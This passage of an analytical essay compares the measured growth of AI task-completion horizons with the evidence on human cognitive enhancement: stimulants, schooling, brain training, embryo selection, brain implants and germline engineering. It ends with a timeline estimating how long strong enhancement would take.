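Applying METR's formula to OpenAI's percentages suggests that both sides are partly right. If three and six hours are used as rough midpoints for the two groups of tasks, the 50% horizon rose from a little under an hour in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon, which reflects more dependable performance, rose only from about 13 minutes to about 17. On OpenAI's own work, the 50% horizon was therefore far below METR's figures but growing nearly as fast. The calculation is crude because it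 uses only two groups of tasks, and the mix of tasks may have changed between March and October.

Independent tests have found smaller gains. In July 2026 METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, and that each further 1% improvement costs them about $2,500 of labour. With up to $10,000 to spend per run, the best two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5% respectively. They started from a record that many people had already improved, and Anthropic has since built stronger models.

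Measuring AI's effect on ordinary programmers has also become harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many developers now run several agents at once, so time per task no longer shows how much they get done.

The speed of AI progress has also surprised people who follow it for a living. A METR researcher made forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, but wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that within about a month she found the ones on software "much too conservative". Ryan Greenblatt, another specialist, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, according to Mowshowitz.

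Each doubling of AI ability makes the next one harder to achieve, but it also supplies more and better research labour. If the extra labour more than makes up for the extra difficulty, doublings come faster and faster. If it doesn't, AI's boost to progress fades. METR saw no significant bottleneck at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted that analysis as well, and one year of data from one company can't show which outcome to expect.

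### What could bend the trend within a few years

Limits on scaling reinforcement learning could cause the first slowdown. A developer that spends 1% of its compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold by raising the share to 50%. After that, the amount can grow only as fast as the total compute budget, so *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update shows no sign of this slowdown on tasks that a program can check.

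Tasks that a program can't check pose a different problem. The trend could continue without delivering what people expect of it, as happened with drug screening. If AI gets steadily better at programming but can't choose a good research question, METR's original chart would hardly show that weakness. The November tasks were a first attempt to measure it, and the models did badly on them.

A shortage of human text seems less likely to halt AI progress suddenly than it did in 2024, because so much recent progress has come from training that doesn't need more of that text. Governments or AI companies might also deliberately slow development, but that depends more on policy than on trends.

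Growth in spending looks the hardest to sustain. Spending has to rise nearly fourfold a year to keep compute growing at its present rate, and power and chips would become limits by about 2030 even if the money were available. If spending stopped growing, compute would still rise by about 30% a year as chips improved. With a threefold gain from algorithms, effective compute would grow about fourfold a year instead of 15-fold, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale. If the time horizon slowed in proportion, its doubling time would go from four months to eight, and in three years it would grow about 23-fold instead of 512-fold. If a shortage of chips for experiments also cut the gain from algorithms to twofold a year, the doubling time would be about 11 months.

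## How much can human cognition be enhanced today?

Human enhancement has no record like METR's from which to project a trend. Researchers have studied each method in separate trials, usually with different tests, so the evidence shows roughly how large today's gains are but not how fast they are growing.

Many trials report the standardised mean difference (SMD), which makes results on different tests easier to compare:

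SMD = (average score with treatment − average score without) ÷ standard deviation of scores

An SMD of 0.2 on an IQ test would be 3 points. On a word-list recall test, it is a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in the number of words recalled, which may be a poor guide to how well someone solves hard problems.

### Stimulants and modafinil

Healthy people who take drugs to improve their cognition mostly take methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), d-amphetamine or modafinil. The first two are prescribed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil is prescribed for narcolepsy. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones et al., 2020) pooled 47 studies that compared one of these drugs with a placebo in healthy adults who were not sleep-deprived.

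| Drug | Studies | Overall SMD | Largest gain on one kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 0.43 (recall) |
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 0.28 (updating memory) |
| d-Amphetamine | 10 | no significant effect | none |

An SMD of 0.21 moves the average person to the 58th percentile of the placebo group, and 0.12 moves them to the 55th. These figures may overstate the drugs' effects. Where a study tried several doses, Roberts and colleagues used the highest, and they could not get the data they needed from more than 20 other studies. Estimates have shrunk as data accumulated. An earlier meta-analysis, cited in the 2015 review *Pills or Push-Ups?*, put methylphenidate's effect on memory at 1.4 standard deviations. The 2015 review concluded that drugs worked no better than exercise, sleep or computer training.

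The trials measured effects in the hours after a dose, so they can't show whether a student who takes methylphenidate for a year learns more than one who doesn't.

Brain scans suggest why the gains are small. In *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025) compared 337 children who had taken a stimulant that morning with more than 5,000 who had not, then checked the result in five healthy adults who took methylphenidate. The drugs altered connections in brain regions involved in wakefulness and reward, much as a longer night's sleep does. The networks that direct attention showed no significant change, although the sample was large enough to detect quite small ones. On this account, stimulants make people more alert and more willing to keep at a task, so they do little for someone who is already alert and motivated.

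This fits a pattern in older experiments that Kay and colleagues review, where weak performers gain the most, and strong performers gain nothing or get worse while believing they have improved. Strong enhancement depends instead on raising the top of the range of ability.

*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a task closer to real work, the knapsack problem, in which participants choose items to pack to get the most value under a weight limit. The trial had 40 healthy participants, according to BPS's *Smart drugs aren’t so smart after all* (2023). All three drugs made them work harder and pack less value. Their chance of finding the best solution, about 50%, did not fall significantly. On methylphenidate they took around 50% longer, and people in the top quarter for productivity on placebo often dropped to the bottom quarter, as Good Morning America reported. Some of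 that drop is probably chance, because people selected for doing unusually well on one day tend to do worse on another. But this effect cannot explain why the whole group packed less value on the drugs.

### Schooling

The evidence that school improves cognition is much stronger than the evidence for any drug. Clever children tend to stay in school longer, so comparing graduates with dropouts cannot show whether school raises intelligence. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, therefore pooled three kinds of study that try to separate the effect of schooling from people's initial ability. These gave 142 estimates from 42 datasets, covering more than 600,000 people.

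| Design | Who is compared | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier test score | People with equal childhood scores but different amounts of schooling | 1.2 |
| Change in the law | People who reached leaving age just before and after it rose | 2.1 |
| School-entry date | Children of almost the same age, a school year apart | 5.2 |

The designs differ partly in when they measure the result. Studies of entry dates test children soon after the extra year, when what they learned is fresh, while studies of changes in the law often test adults decades later. That makes 2 points the safer estimate of the lasting effect.

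These points may not represent general ability. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary (2015) used data on 1,091 Scots who took tests at age 11 and again around 70. The data best fitted a model in which schooling improved particular skills directly, without raising the general factor that makes people who do well on one test do well on others. Improving a particular skill, such as vocabulary, is useful but would not give people the philosophical ability that Benson-Tilsen wants.

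Rich countries have also largely used up the potential of schooling already. The effect of keeping teenagers in school until 16 instead of 14 does not show how much another year would add for someone with a doctorate, who is more likely to work on a hard research problem.

### Brain training and electrical stimulation

Brain-training companies promise that a few minutes of computer games a day will bring some of the benefits of school. Players get better at the games, but it is disputed whether they also get better at things they did not practise, an effect called transfer.

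In 2010 Adrian Owen and colleagues published a trial in which 11,430 people trained online several times a week for six weeks. Participants improved at every task they practised, but not at untrained tasks, even closely related ones. Supporters of brain training replied that the games were too easy. They preferred the dual n-back, in which squares light up while a voice reads out letters, and the player has to notice when either matches the one n steps earlier. Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues had reported in 2008 that a few weeks of dual n-back training raised scores on a test of abstract reasoning.

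Whether training working memory appears to improve other abilities depends on the comparison group. People who train expect to improve, and they try harder on the final test than people who merely wait. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) pooled 145 comparisons from 87 publications on this training. When the comparison group had done some other activity, trainees did better on similar memory tasks but showed no convincing gain in reasoning, reading or arithmetic. In the same year, the company behind the popular Lumosity games paid $2 million to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had deceived customers about such benefits.

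Electrical stimulation has a more mixed record. The most common form passes a current of one or two milliamps between electrodes on the scalp. Jared Horvath and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of single sessions in healthy people and found no reliable effect on any cognitive measure, though critics thought their rules for combining studies were too strict. One possible reason is that skin and skull stop about three-quarters of the current, as Mihály Vöröslakos and colleagues (2018) showed in experiments on human cadavers.

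Newer methods use alternating current tuned to the rhythms of particular brain regions. Shrey Grover and colleagues (2022) stimulated volunteers aged 65 to 88 for 20 minutes on each of four days, and their recall of word lists was still better a month later. The study had 150 volunteers, but only about 20 in each group. Nobody has shown that the gain carries over to reasoning, or that young adults with good memories would benefit.

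### The arithmetic of embryo selection

Embryo selection determines which of several possible children will be born, rather than changing an existing person. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA to calculate the embryo's polygenic score.

The average gain from implanting the embryo with the highest score, compared with picking one at random, is:

expected gain = i(n) × s

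Here s is the standard deviation of the predicted IQ among one couple's embryos, and i(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean on average, in standard deviations. The value of i(n) is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Each additional embryo adds less because it is less likely to beat the best one so far.

Shulman and Bostrom set s at 7.5 points. In their simulation of 10 million couples, described in the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), choosing the best of ten gained 11.5 points. The formula gives nearly the same gain, 1.54 × 7.5 = 11.55 points.

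That figure assumes almost perfect prediction. The variance in IQ is 225 (15 squared). If genes account for half of it, and genetic variance among siblings is about half that of the population, then siblings' genetic variance is a quarter of 225, or about 56, which gives a standard deviation of 7.5 points. A gain of 11.5 points would require the score to capture all of that genetic variation.

Real scores capture only part of it. If a score explains a share R² of the variance in the population, and predicts equally well within families, then:

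s = 15 × √(R²/2)

A score that explains 10% of the variance gives an s of 3.4 points, so the best of ten gains about 5 points instead of 11.5. The gain is proportional to the square root of the variance explained, so a score that explains a fifth as much variance still gives almost half the gain.

| Variance explained | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (perfect genetic prediction) | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |
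| 14% | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 4.9% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The 14% and 4.9% come from the geneticist Sasha Gusev's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, in The Infinitesimal. He took 14% from a large study of siblings as the most that a polygenic score for IQ could ever explain within families, and 4.9% as what the score available when he wrote did explain. He points out that even the 6-point gain in his best case is smaller than the 8 points by which one person's result typically changes on a retest a month later. This comparison shows why a family would never notice the gain, though it is a little unfair because a real gain, unlike retest noise, does not average out over many children.

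### Why the real gain is smaller

Most genetic scores predict less well within families than in the population. Researchers build them from variants that are more common in people with high test scores or long schooling. Some of those variants have no effect on intelligence but are more common in well-off families or in groups with better schools. They help predict which of two strangers will score higher, but not which of two embryos from the same couple will, because both embryos would grow up in the same home. If a third of a score's apparent effect came from family background, the 5-point gain would fall to about 3.5.

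The second problem is the supply of embryos. Ten healthy ones is optimistic, since the median is about five, according to Gwern Branwen's analysis *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. For a score that explains 10% of the variance, having five embryos instead of ten cuts the gain from 5.2 points to 3.9, or to 2.6 if a third of the effect is again background. The best embryo also may not survive freezing, and the next best may fail to implant. Using the best score available in 2016, Branwen calculated a gain of about 3 points from ten embryos before accounting for such losses. After he modelled the losses in two real groups of patients, the gain was 0.4 points in one and 0.7 in the other.

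In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) combined theory with simulated embryos and estimated a similar average gain of about 2.5 IQ points, with wide uncertainty for any one child. The formula gives the same 2.5 points for five embryos and a score that explains 4% of the variance.

The researchers also tested real families. In 28 families with about ten adult children each, they used DNA to predict which child would be the tallest. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the prediction was right in seven families, and that in five the chosen child was shorter than the family's average. Guessing would have been right in about three. The prediction therefore did better than guessing, but parents who relied on it would usually have picked the wrong child. Intelligence is far harder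 to predict from DNA than height.

Choosing embryos for IQ leaves much to chance. The IQs of children of the same parents vary with a standard deviation of up to 11 points. By a rough calculation, if parents use a score that explains 10% of the variance to choose the best of ten embryos, the child has about a 30% chance of a lower IQ than their average embryo would have had. With five embryos and the score that explains 4.9%, the chance is 40%.

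The scores may also have a flaw that nobody understands yet. A 2022 study of British data separated the effect of a child's own variants on cognitive ability from the effect associated with the same variants in the parents. The correlation between the two effects was −0.59, as if variants that raised a child's ability when the child carried them lowered it when a parent did. The effects should have been unrelated or positively correlated. Gusev doubts that the negative correlation is real and suspects hidden biases in the data, which would also distort the scores that companies build from such data.

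### What companies sell

Genomic Prediction announced the first baby from polygenic selection in 2021, and a rival, Orchid, opened in 2023. Both screened for disease and refused to rank embryos by intelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, that changed in mid-2025, when Nucleus, which had sold genetic tests to adults, offered to predict IQ, height and eye colour from the raw data that Genomic Prediction gives to parents. Weeks later another start-up, Herasight, announced an IQ predictor and said that selecting embryos with it could add 6 to 9 points, with a gain of 6 for parents choosing among five embryos. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, declares a conflict of interest over Herasight.

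In late 2025 Nucleus advertised in the New York subway with the slogan "Have your best baby". Some of the ads said that IQ is 50% genetic. That figure may be about right, but it belongs in the first row of the table above, not in the lower rows with the scores on sale.

Herasight's claim is harder to judge. To gain 6 points from five embryos, a score has to explain nearly 24% of the variance with no loss within families. That is almost five times what Gusev credited to existing scores, and well above his ceiling of 14%. Part of the gap may arise because large genetic studies often measure intelligence with a very short quiz, such as UK Biobank's 13 questions in two minutes, and no score can predict the random part of someone's result. If the quiz captures only 60% of the variance in real ability, Gusev's ceiling rises from 14% to 23%. Herasight's figure would then be possible, but only if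 its predictor were already about as good as this kind of predictor can get.

Alexander is reassured that Alex Young, a geneticist known for exposing inflated scores, works with Herasight and vouches for its research. Young is an expert, but he is no longer independent of the company. Herasight did criticise Genomic Prediction for reporting accuracy among strangers when the right standard is accuracy among siblings, and it accused Nucleus of making misleading predictions. Accuracy also depends on ancestry, because most of the data come from Europeans. By Herasight's own figures, choosing among five embryos cuts the risk of diabetes by 47% for a European family and by 29% for an African one.

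Companies usually advertise reductions in disease risk, which sound much larger than a few IQ points. Gusev shows that the same selection can produce both a small average change and a large reduction in risk. In his simulation, choosing among ten embryos lowers body mass index by about one point. If "obese" means an index above 40, this cuts the risk of obesity by nearly 45%, mainly by moving people from 41 to 40. A company could make a gain of a few IQ points sound just as impressive by counting how many children it keeps above some cut-off.

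Researchers outside the companies mostly advise against routine use of polygenic screening. The review *Foretelling the Future* calls it experimental and says most of the data come from models rather than children. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* usually found only modest differences in breast-cancer scores between real embryos, and it does not recommend using such scores on their own. Alexander replies to critics that the scores predict differences between grown siblings, and an embryo has the same DNA as the adult it becomes. This is a good argument that selection works to some degree, but it doesn't show how well.

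Researchers can't settle whether polygenic embryo selection raises intelligence until selected children grow up, and none have yet. The first was born in 2020, is now six, and was selected for health. Children selected for intelligence are younger still. To detect a gain of 2.7 IQ points reliably, a trial would also have to compare about 480 selected children with 480 others.

### Brain implants

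Brain–computer interfaces have produced the most striking results of any method here, but those results came from people who had lost an ability. In the best-known trials, surgeons place tiny electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech or the hand. When the patient tries to speak, software turns the firing of neurons near the electrodes into likely speech sounds, and a language model turns those sounds into likely words.

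| Trial | Participant | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2021 | One man with a spinal injury | Imagined handwriting | 90 characters a minute, about 18 words |
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | One woman with motor neurone disease | Attempted speech | 62 words a minute, 24% of them wrong |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | One woman after a stroke | Attempted speech | 78 words a minute, about 25% wrong |
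| Card and colleagues, 2024 | One man with motor neurone disease | Attempted speech | About 32 words a minute, 2.5% wrong |

People speak at about 150 words a minute in ordinary conversation and type at nearly 40 on a phone. For somebody who can't speak, 32 accurate words a minute is an enormous gain, but for a healthy person this method would be slower than speaking or typing, and it requires brain surgery.

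Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, has put implants in more people than any of these trials, reporting 21 participants by January 2026. Most use the device to control a computer. Neuralink's first patient moved a cursor at about 8 bits per second, while the company's engineers reached about 10 with a mouse. So the implant came close to restoring the normal rate of control.

Better hardware may not raise that rate by much. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimate that people do almost everything, from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, at around 10 bits per second. If the limit is in how the brain forms decisions, most of the capacity of a faster connection from the brain would go unused. The estimate concerns what people express, so it might not apply to a device that altered thinking itself.

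A few experiments have tried to alter thinking with implants, all in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate their seizures. Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) stimulated 25 patients when a program predicted they would fail to memorise a word, and recall improved by 15%. In the same year, Robert Hampson and colleagues stimulated eight patients with patterns of brain activity associated with successful memories, and the patients did about 35% better on a memory test. But Joshua Jacobs and colleagues (2016) found in 49 patients that stimulating the brain's memory regions made memory worse, so the timing and location of stimulation evidently matter. Many people with epilepsy already have memory problems, so they have more room for improvement than healthy people.

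No published trial has raised a healthy person's cognition with an implant. One healthy man, the neurologist Phil Kennedy, is known to have had electrodes implanted in his brain for research. He paid a surgeon in Belize to do it in 2014 so that he could study his own speech. He temporarily lost the ability to talk after the operation, and later had most of the equipment removed.

### Gene editing

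Gene editing has not raised anyone's intelligence, and no published trial has attempted it. The nearest evidence is from animals. In 1999 Joe Tsien and colleagues bred mice whose brains made more of one receptor protein, and the mice learned faster and remembered longer. In the 27 years since, nobody has turned that result into a treatment for people.

Only three children are known to have grown from edited embryos, the first two of them twins born in 2018. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui altered a gene called CCR5 in the embryos to make the children resistant to HIV. Mice that lack the same gene do better on some memory tests, which led to speculation that the twins might be cleverer too. No test results for the children have appeared, and three children are too few to reveal a difference of a few points.

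Gene editing works in medicine when a single gene causes the disease and doctors can reach the right cells. The first approved treatment, for sickle-cell disease, edits blood cells outside the body. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia corrected a single faulty gene in a baby boy's liver. Neither condition holds for intelligence. A 2018 study of 1.1 million people found 1,271 variants associated with time spent in education, and a typical variant was associated with less than two extra weeks of school. Scientists would need to edit a great many variants to make a noticeable difference, but Branwen notes that current methods can make only a few different changes at once. They would also have to identify which variants influence intelligence. Embryo selection can use any variant that sits near an influential one, because the two are usually inherited together, but editing that nearby variant would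 have no effect.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who wants the method to succeed, lists further difficulties with using it on adult brains. The editing molecules have to reach a large share of the brain's neurons, and they can damage DNA in the process. Many of the relevant genes act while the brain is growing and then switch off, so editing them at age 30 may be too late.

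## How long would large enhancement take?

Because adult brains are so hard to edit, Benson-Tilsen expects strong enhancement to come from germline engineering, choosing or changing a child's genome before pregnancy begins. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* divides the work into four tasks. Scientists must know which genome to aim for, make a cell that has it, learn which epigenome (the chemical marks on DNA that control which genes are active) leads to healthy development, and give the cell those marks. He considers the first task solved well enough, the second probably not that hard, and the last the main bottleneck. He is also an advocate, having co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, a non-profit that promotes this technology, as Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports.

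### Breeding in a dish

Ordinary embryo selection adds only a few IQ points because one couple's embryos don't differ very much. Repeated selection would overcome this limit. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from stem cells, fertilise the eggs, read the embryos' DNA, take stem cells from the best embryos and start again. Only an embryo from the last round would go into a womb, so a generation might take months instead of 25 years. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would add at most 65 IQ points, and ten rounds at most 130, if DNA could be used to predict IQ almost perfectly.

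Benson-Tilsen's estimate relies on existing scores instead:

gain in IQ = 15 × √R² × (rise in the score, in standard deviations)

He considers a score that explains just over 12% of the variance in IQ, so √R² is about one-third. Raising the score by ten standard deviations would then add 50 IQ points. If the score explained 4.9% of the variance, which is Gusev's figure for existing scores within families, the same increase would add 33 points.

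Choosing the best of 100 embryos raises a couple's score by about 1.8 standard deviations, so a rise of ten standard deviations takes about six rounds. Benson-Tilsen prefers a version without embryos, in which scientists would put cells in a dish through meiosis, the division that makes eggs and sperm, then combine the best of the resulting cells and repeat. He guesses this would cost roughly $100,000 and take a few months, provided someone first learns to produce cells that keep growing after meiosis.

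Even a 50-point gain falls well short of his goal. It would give an average couple's child an IQ of about 150, which some 3.5 million people alive today would reach. Reaching seven standard deviations would require 21 standard deviations of selection at the same accuracy, or much more accurate predictors and unusually able parents.

### Twenty-four times the people, five times the prediction

Better scores come from genome-wide association studies, which test millions of genetic variants for links to a trait. Giving intelligence tests to a million people is difficult, so researchers often use years of schooling as a proxy, as *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores* explains. The largest study of schooling in the table is *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families* (Okbay, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It also recalculated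 the earlier scores by a single method, so the figures are comparable.

| Study | People | Variance in schooling explained | Points gained per doubling of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 126,559 | 2.6% | |
| 2016, first sample | 293,723 | 5.8% | 2.6 |
| 2016, both samples | 405,072 | 6.9% | 2.4 |
| 2018 | 1,131,881 | 10.1% | 2.1 |
| 2022 | 3,037,499 | 13.3% | 2.2 |

The genetic score from the 2013 study originally explained about 2% of the variation in educational attainment, according to *Genetic Variation Associated with Differential Educational Attainment in Adults*. The 2022 score explains an average of 12% in a sample of older Americans and 16% in a younger one.

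The number of people studied doubled about every two years, as fast as transistor counts under Moore's law. The variance explained rose by only two or three percentage points per doubling, so it grew roughly linearly while the number of people grew exponentially. The benefit for embryo selection grew even more slowly, because it depends on the square root of the variance explained. Studying 24 times as many people raised the benefit by a factor of only 2.2.

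A standard formula from quantitative genetics describes how prediction improves with sample size:

R² = h²/(1 + M/(Nh²))

N is the number of people studied, h² is the largest share of variance that the measured variants could explain, and M is the number of effectively independent stretches of DNA. At first R² grows almost in proportion to N, but it levels off at h². Fitting the formula to the first and last studies gives an h² of 16%, and the curve comes within a percentage point of the three results in between. On that curve, a study of ten million people would explain only about 15% of the variance.

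The 16% ceiling may be too low, as ceilings fitted to early data often are. Twin studies put the heritability of schooling at about 40%, according to *Nurture might be nature*. Part of the gap between the two figures probably comes from rare variants that genome-wide studies measure poorly. When Okbay and colleagues applied newer software to the 2022 data and included more variants, the variance explained rose slightly, to 14.3%.

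The input may not keep doubling either. Almost all the growth after 2018 came from customers of 23andMe, a DNA-testing company that filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. The number of its customers in the study rose from about 365,000 to 2.3 million.

The schooling score is less useful for embryo selection than these figures suggest. When Okbay and colleagues allowed for the parents' scores, the link between a person's own score and their schooling fell by about half, which would halve the gain from choosing among siblings. *Within- and between-family genetic effects on educational achievement* (2026) finds a similar problem in children, attributing between 10% and 65% of the scores' predictive power to differences in environment.

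Genetic scores built from cognitive tests lose much less predictive power when researchers control for the parents. But one of the largest studies of adult intelligence covered only about 270,000 people, and its score predicts about 5% of the variance. Money could improve this step by paying for more people to take a good test, but computing can't substitute for their data.

### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

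Repeated selection requires far more eggs than any woman can supply. In 2016 the Japanese biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi and his team turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs, which produced healthy, fertile pups. The human version is still at an earlier stage. In June 2026 the Californian company Conception announced, in *The first early human eggs from stem cells*, that it had made early human eggs from blood cells. Its scientists turn the blood cells into stem cells, and then into egg precursors and supporting cells, which together form "mini-ovaries". The eggs have entered meiosis but have not matured.

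This is the company's own account of its results. *US startup creates human egg cells from stem cells* (Raj, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Matt Krisiloff, said a lot of work remained before clinical trials. When a woman asked him whether to hold off on freezing more of her eggs, he said that freezing was probably still a good idea.

Conception thinks there are no useful shortcuts, so it copies each stage of natural egg development as closely as it can. That may be the safest approach, but it limits the speed of repeated selection. An egg takes months to grow in the body, so a round of selection that copied the whole process might take most of a year.

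In 2025, researchers in Oregon tried a different method. They replaced the nucleus of a donated egg with one from a skin cell, then made the egg discard half of its 46 chromosomes so that a sperm could supply the rest. About ten of the resulting embryos survived for several days, but they had many abnormalities. According to Observador's *Cientistas avançam no tratamento da infertilidade criando óvulos artificiais* (2025), Paula Amato, one of the researchers, said it would be at least ten years before patients benefited. Each attempt also uses up a donated egg, so the method would not provide the hundreds of eggs that repeated selection requires.

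Lab-grown human sperm faces similar doubts. In *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis*, Delange (2026) describes how researchers have examined claims about it and what scientific and safety problems remain.

### Who is editing embryos, and what the law allows

Editing many variants directly could replace some of this selection, but the companies now working on heritable editing say they aim to prevent diseases, usually single-gene ones. Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised about $30 million from investors including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026). Its founder, Lucas Harrington, quoted in Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*, says it is doing only preclinical research and will publish the results, good or bad, before considering human trials. The same piece relays press reports that the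 company has considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

A rival, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after what its co-founder Cathy Tie called a "co-founder conflict". Tie then started Origin Genomics in New York. According to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), the company tests gene editors on stem cells from embryos donated by affected families. Tie says she has no interest in enhancement. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that the companies are being honest and thinks their real business is improving babies. Some people in this field do want enhancement. Undark reports open interest in engineering smarter children at a meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley in June 2025.

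The US Congress forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to consider trials with gene-edited embryos and has renewed the ban every year since 2015. The ban covers embryos created or modified to carry a heritable genetic modification. Repeated selection only reshuffles existing variants, so lawyers could dispute whether the ban applies, but the FDA would probably still require trials of lab-grown eggs. British law allows licensed research on edited embryos but not their use in pregnancies, and doesn't let clinics treat patients with lab-grown eggs or sperm. In May 2025 three international gene- and cell-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing.

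A company could move to a country with looser rules. R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist and emeritus professor of law, told NPR that she is very worried about "genome-editing tourism". Moving could shorten the legal step, but mainly by skipping the safety tests that stricter countries require. Serious harm to a child could then delay the whole field.

### One timeline, from 2026 to 2067

The timeline in the table below starts at the end of 2026. It assumes that the steps happen one after another and that each succeeds on the first attempt. It leaves out better prediction because researchers can work on that during the other steps.

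| Step | Years | Finished | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature, healthy eggs and sperm from stem cells | 6 | 2032 | Money for parallel experiments; AI to choose and analyse them |
| Six rounds of selection with a normal epigenome | 4 | 2036 | Money and AI, until cell growth sets the pace |
| Safety tests, including monkeys raised to adulthood | 6 | 2042 | AI could reject bad methods earlier; monkeys grow no faster |
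| Legal permission | 2 | 2044 | Politics, or moving abroad |
| Conception and pregnancy | 1 | 2045 | Nothing |
| Childhood and training | 22 | 2067 | Better teaching, slightly |

The first four durations are guesses. Six years for mature eggs is optimistic, since it took ten years to get from working mouse eggs to immature human ones. Four years allows eight months for each round of selection. Monkeys such as macaques take four or five years to grow up, and a test of their offspring would take longer.

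Mitochondrial donation is a useful precedent for the safety and legal steps. It replaces a mother's faulty mitochondria, which carry only 37 genes. Researchers in Newcastle demonstrated it in human embryos in 2010, Parliament legalised it in 2015, and doctors reported the first eight British babies in July 2025. The timeline allows eight years for both safety tests and permission, although enhancement would be a much larger and more controversial change.

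Amdahl's law, which describes the limited benefit of parallel processors, also applies to how much AI could help here. If AI made the first two steps ten times faster, the first enhanced researchers would start work in 2058 instead of 2067. If money, AI and politics cut the time for the first four steps to zero, the researchers would still not start until 2049. That would shorten the total from 41 years to 23, a speed-up of only 1.8 times.

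The last step could be shorter for exceptional children. The mathematician Terence Tao had his doctorate by 21. If enhanced children matched him and did useful research even earlier, at 16, the date would move from 2067 to 2061. But strong enhancement also requires many people, and regulators might not allow thousands of births until they had watched the first few children grow. A five-year wait would delay the main group until about 2072.

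Ordinary embryo selection skips the first four steps because clinics already offer it. A child whose parents chose an embryo for its predicted IQ in 2026 could be a researcher by about 2049, but the expected gain is only a few IQ points.

Slow feedback is another disadvantage. An AI developer can test a new model within days of training it, change the method and try again. Someone who improves an embryo selection method has to wait at least several years to test the children's reasoning, and decades to see what research they do. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that the children have to grow up, but he thinks there is probably enough time.

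### Prediction without understanding

Allen and Greaves thought the brain's complexity would slow any technology that depends on understanding the brain. Embryo selection largely avoids this problem because it uses polygenic scores, which come from a huge statistical fit and don't require anyone to know what each variant does. A score works equally well whether a variant changes how neurons grow before birth or how long a child will sit still in class. A chemist who wanted the same effect from a drug would have to learn what thousands of variants do, and when. People who judge the genetic route by the slow progress of neuroscience may therefore be too pessimistic about it.

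Two kinds of evidence support this argument. First, the effects of common variants seem to add up. Okbay and colleagues searched data from 2.6 million people for variants where two copies don't have twice the effect of one, and found none. Second, animal breeders changed traits greatly long before they could read DNA. At eight weeks, chickens of a 2005 meat breed weighed more than four times as much as chickens of a 1957 breed raised on the same feed.

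Fast-growing chicken breeds are prone to leg and heart problems, which breeders could see and partly correct because they raised every generation. In a dish, six generations would pass without any child growing up, so nobody would notice a harmful side effect until after the last round. Breeders who select by DNA also find that their scores become less accurate after a few generations unless they measure new animals, because inheritance gradually separates the variants in the score from the ones that cause the effect. Benson-Tilsen's figure of ten standard deviations depends on the score staying accurate throughout, even far outside the range of anyone who has ever lived.

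Editing requires more understanding than selection because it works only if it changes the variants that cause the effect. Even those variants may act through a person's environment. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Benjamin, Laibson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of variants that are linked to lung cancer probably because they influence how much people smoke. Editing them might do little in a country without tobacco. Similarly, a variant that keeps children in school might not affect their ability to solve new problems.

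The argument covers only the choice of genome. Growing a healthy egg and giving it the right epigenome are ordinary biological problems, for which understanding the mechanisms matters a great deal.

### Methods that would skip childhood

A method that enhances adults would save more than 20 years. Even if it took until 2060 to invent and test, it would produce enhanced researchers sooner than germline enhancement would. It would also give results within months, so scientists could improve it much faster.

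Benson-Tilsen thinks gene editing in adult brains could add two or three standard deviations at best. This is a guess, and he says he made up the numbers in his summary table. If it is right, doctors could still achieve strong enhancement by treating people who are already very able. A scientist three standard deviations above the mean could reach five or six, a level found in one person in several million or even one in a billion.

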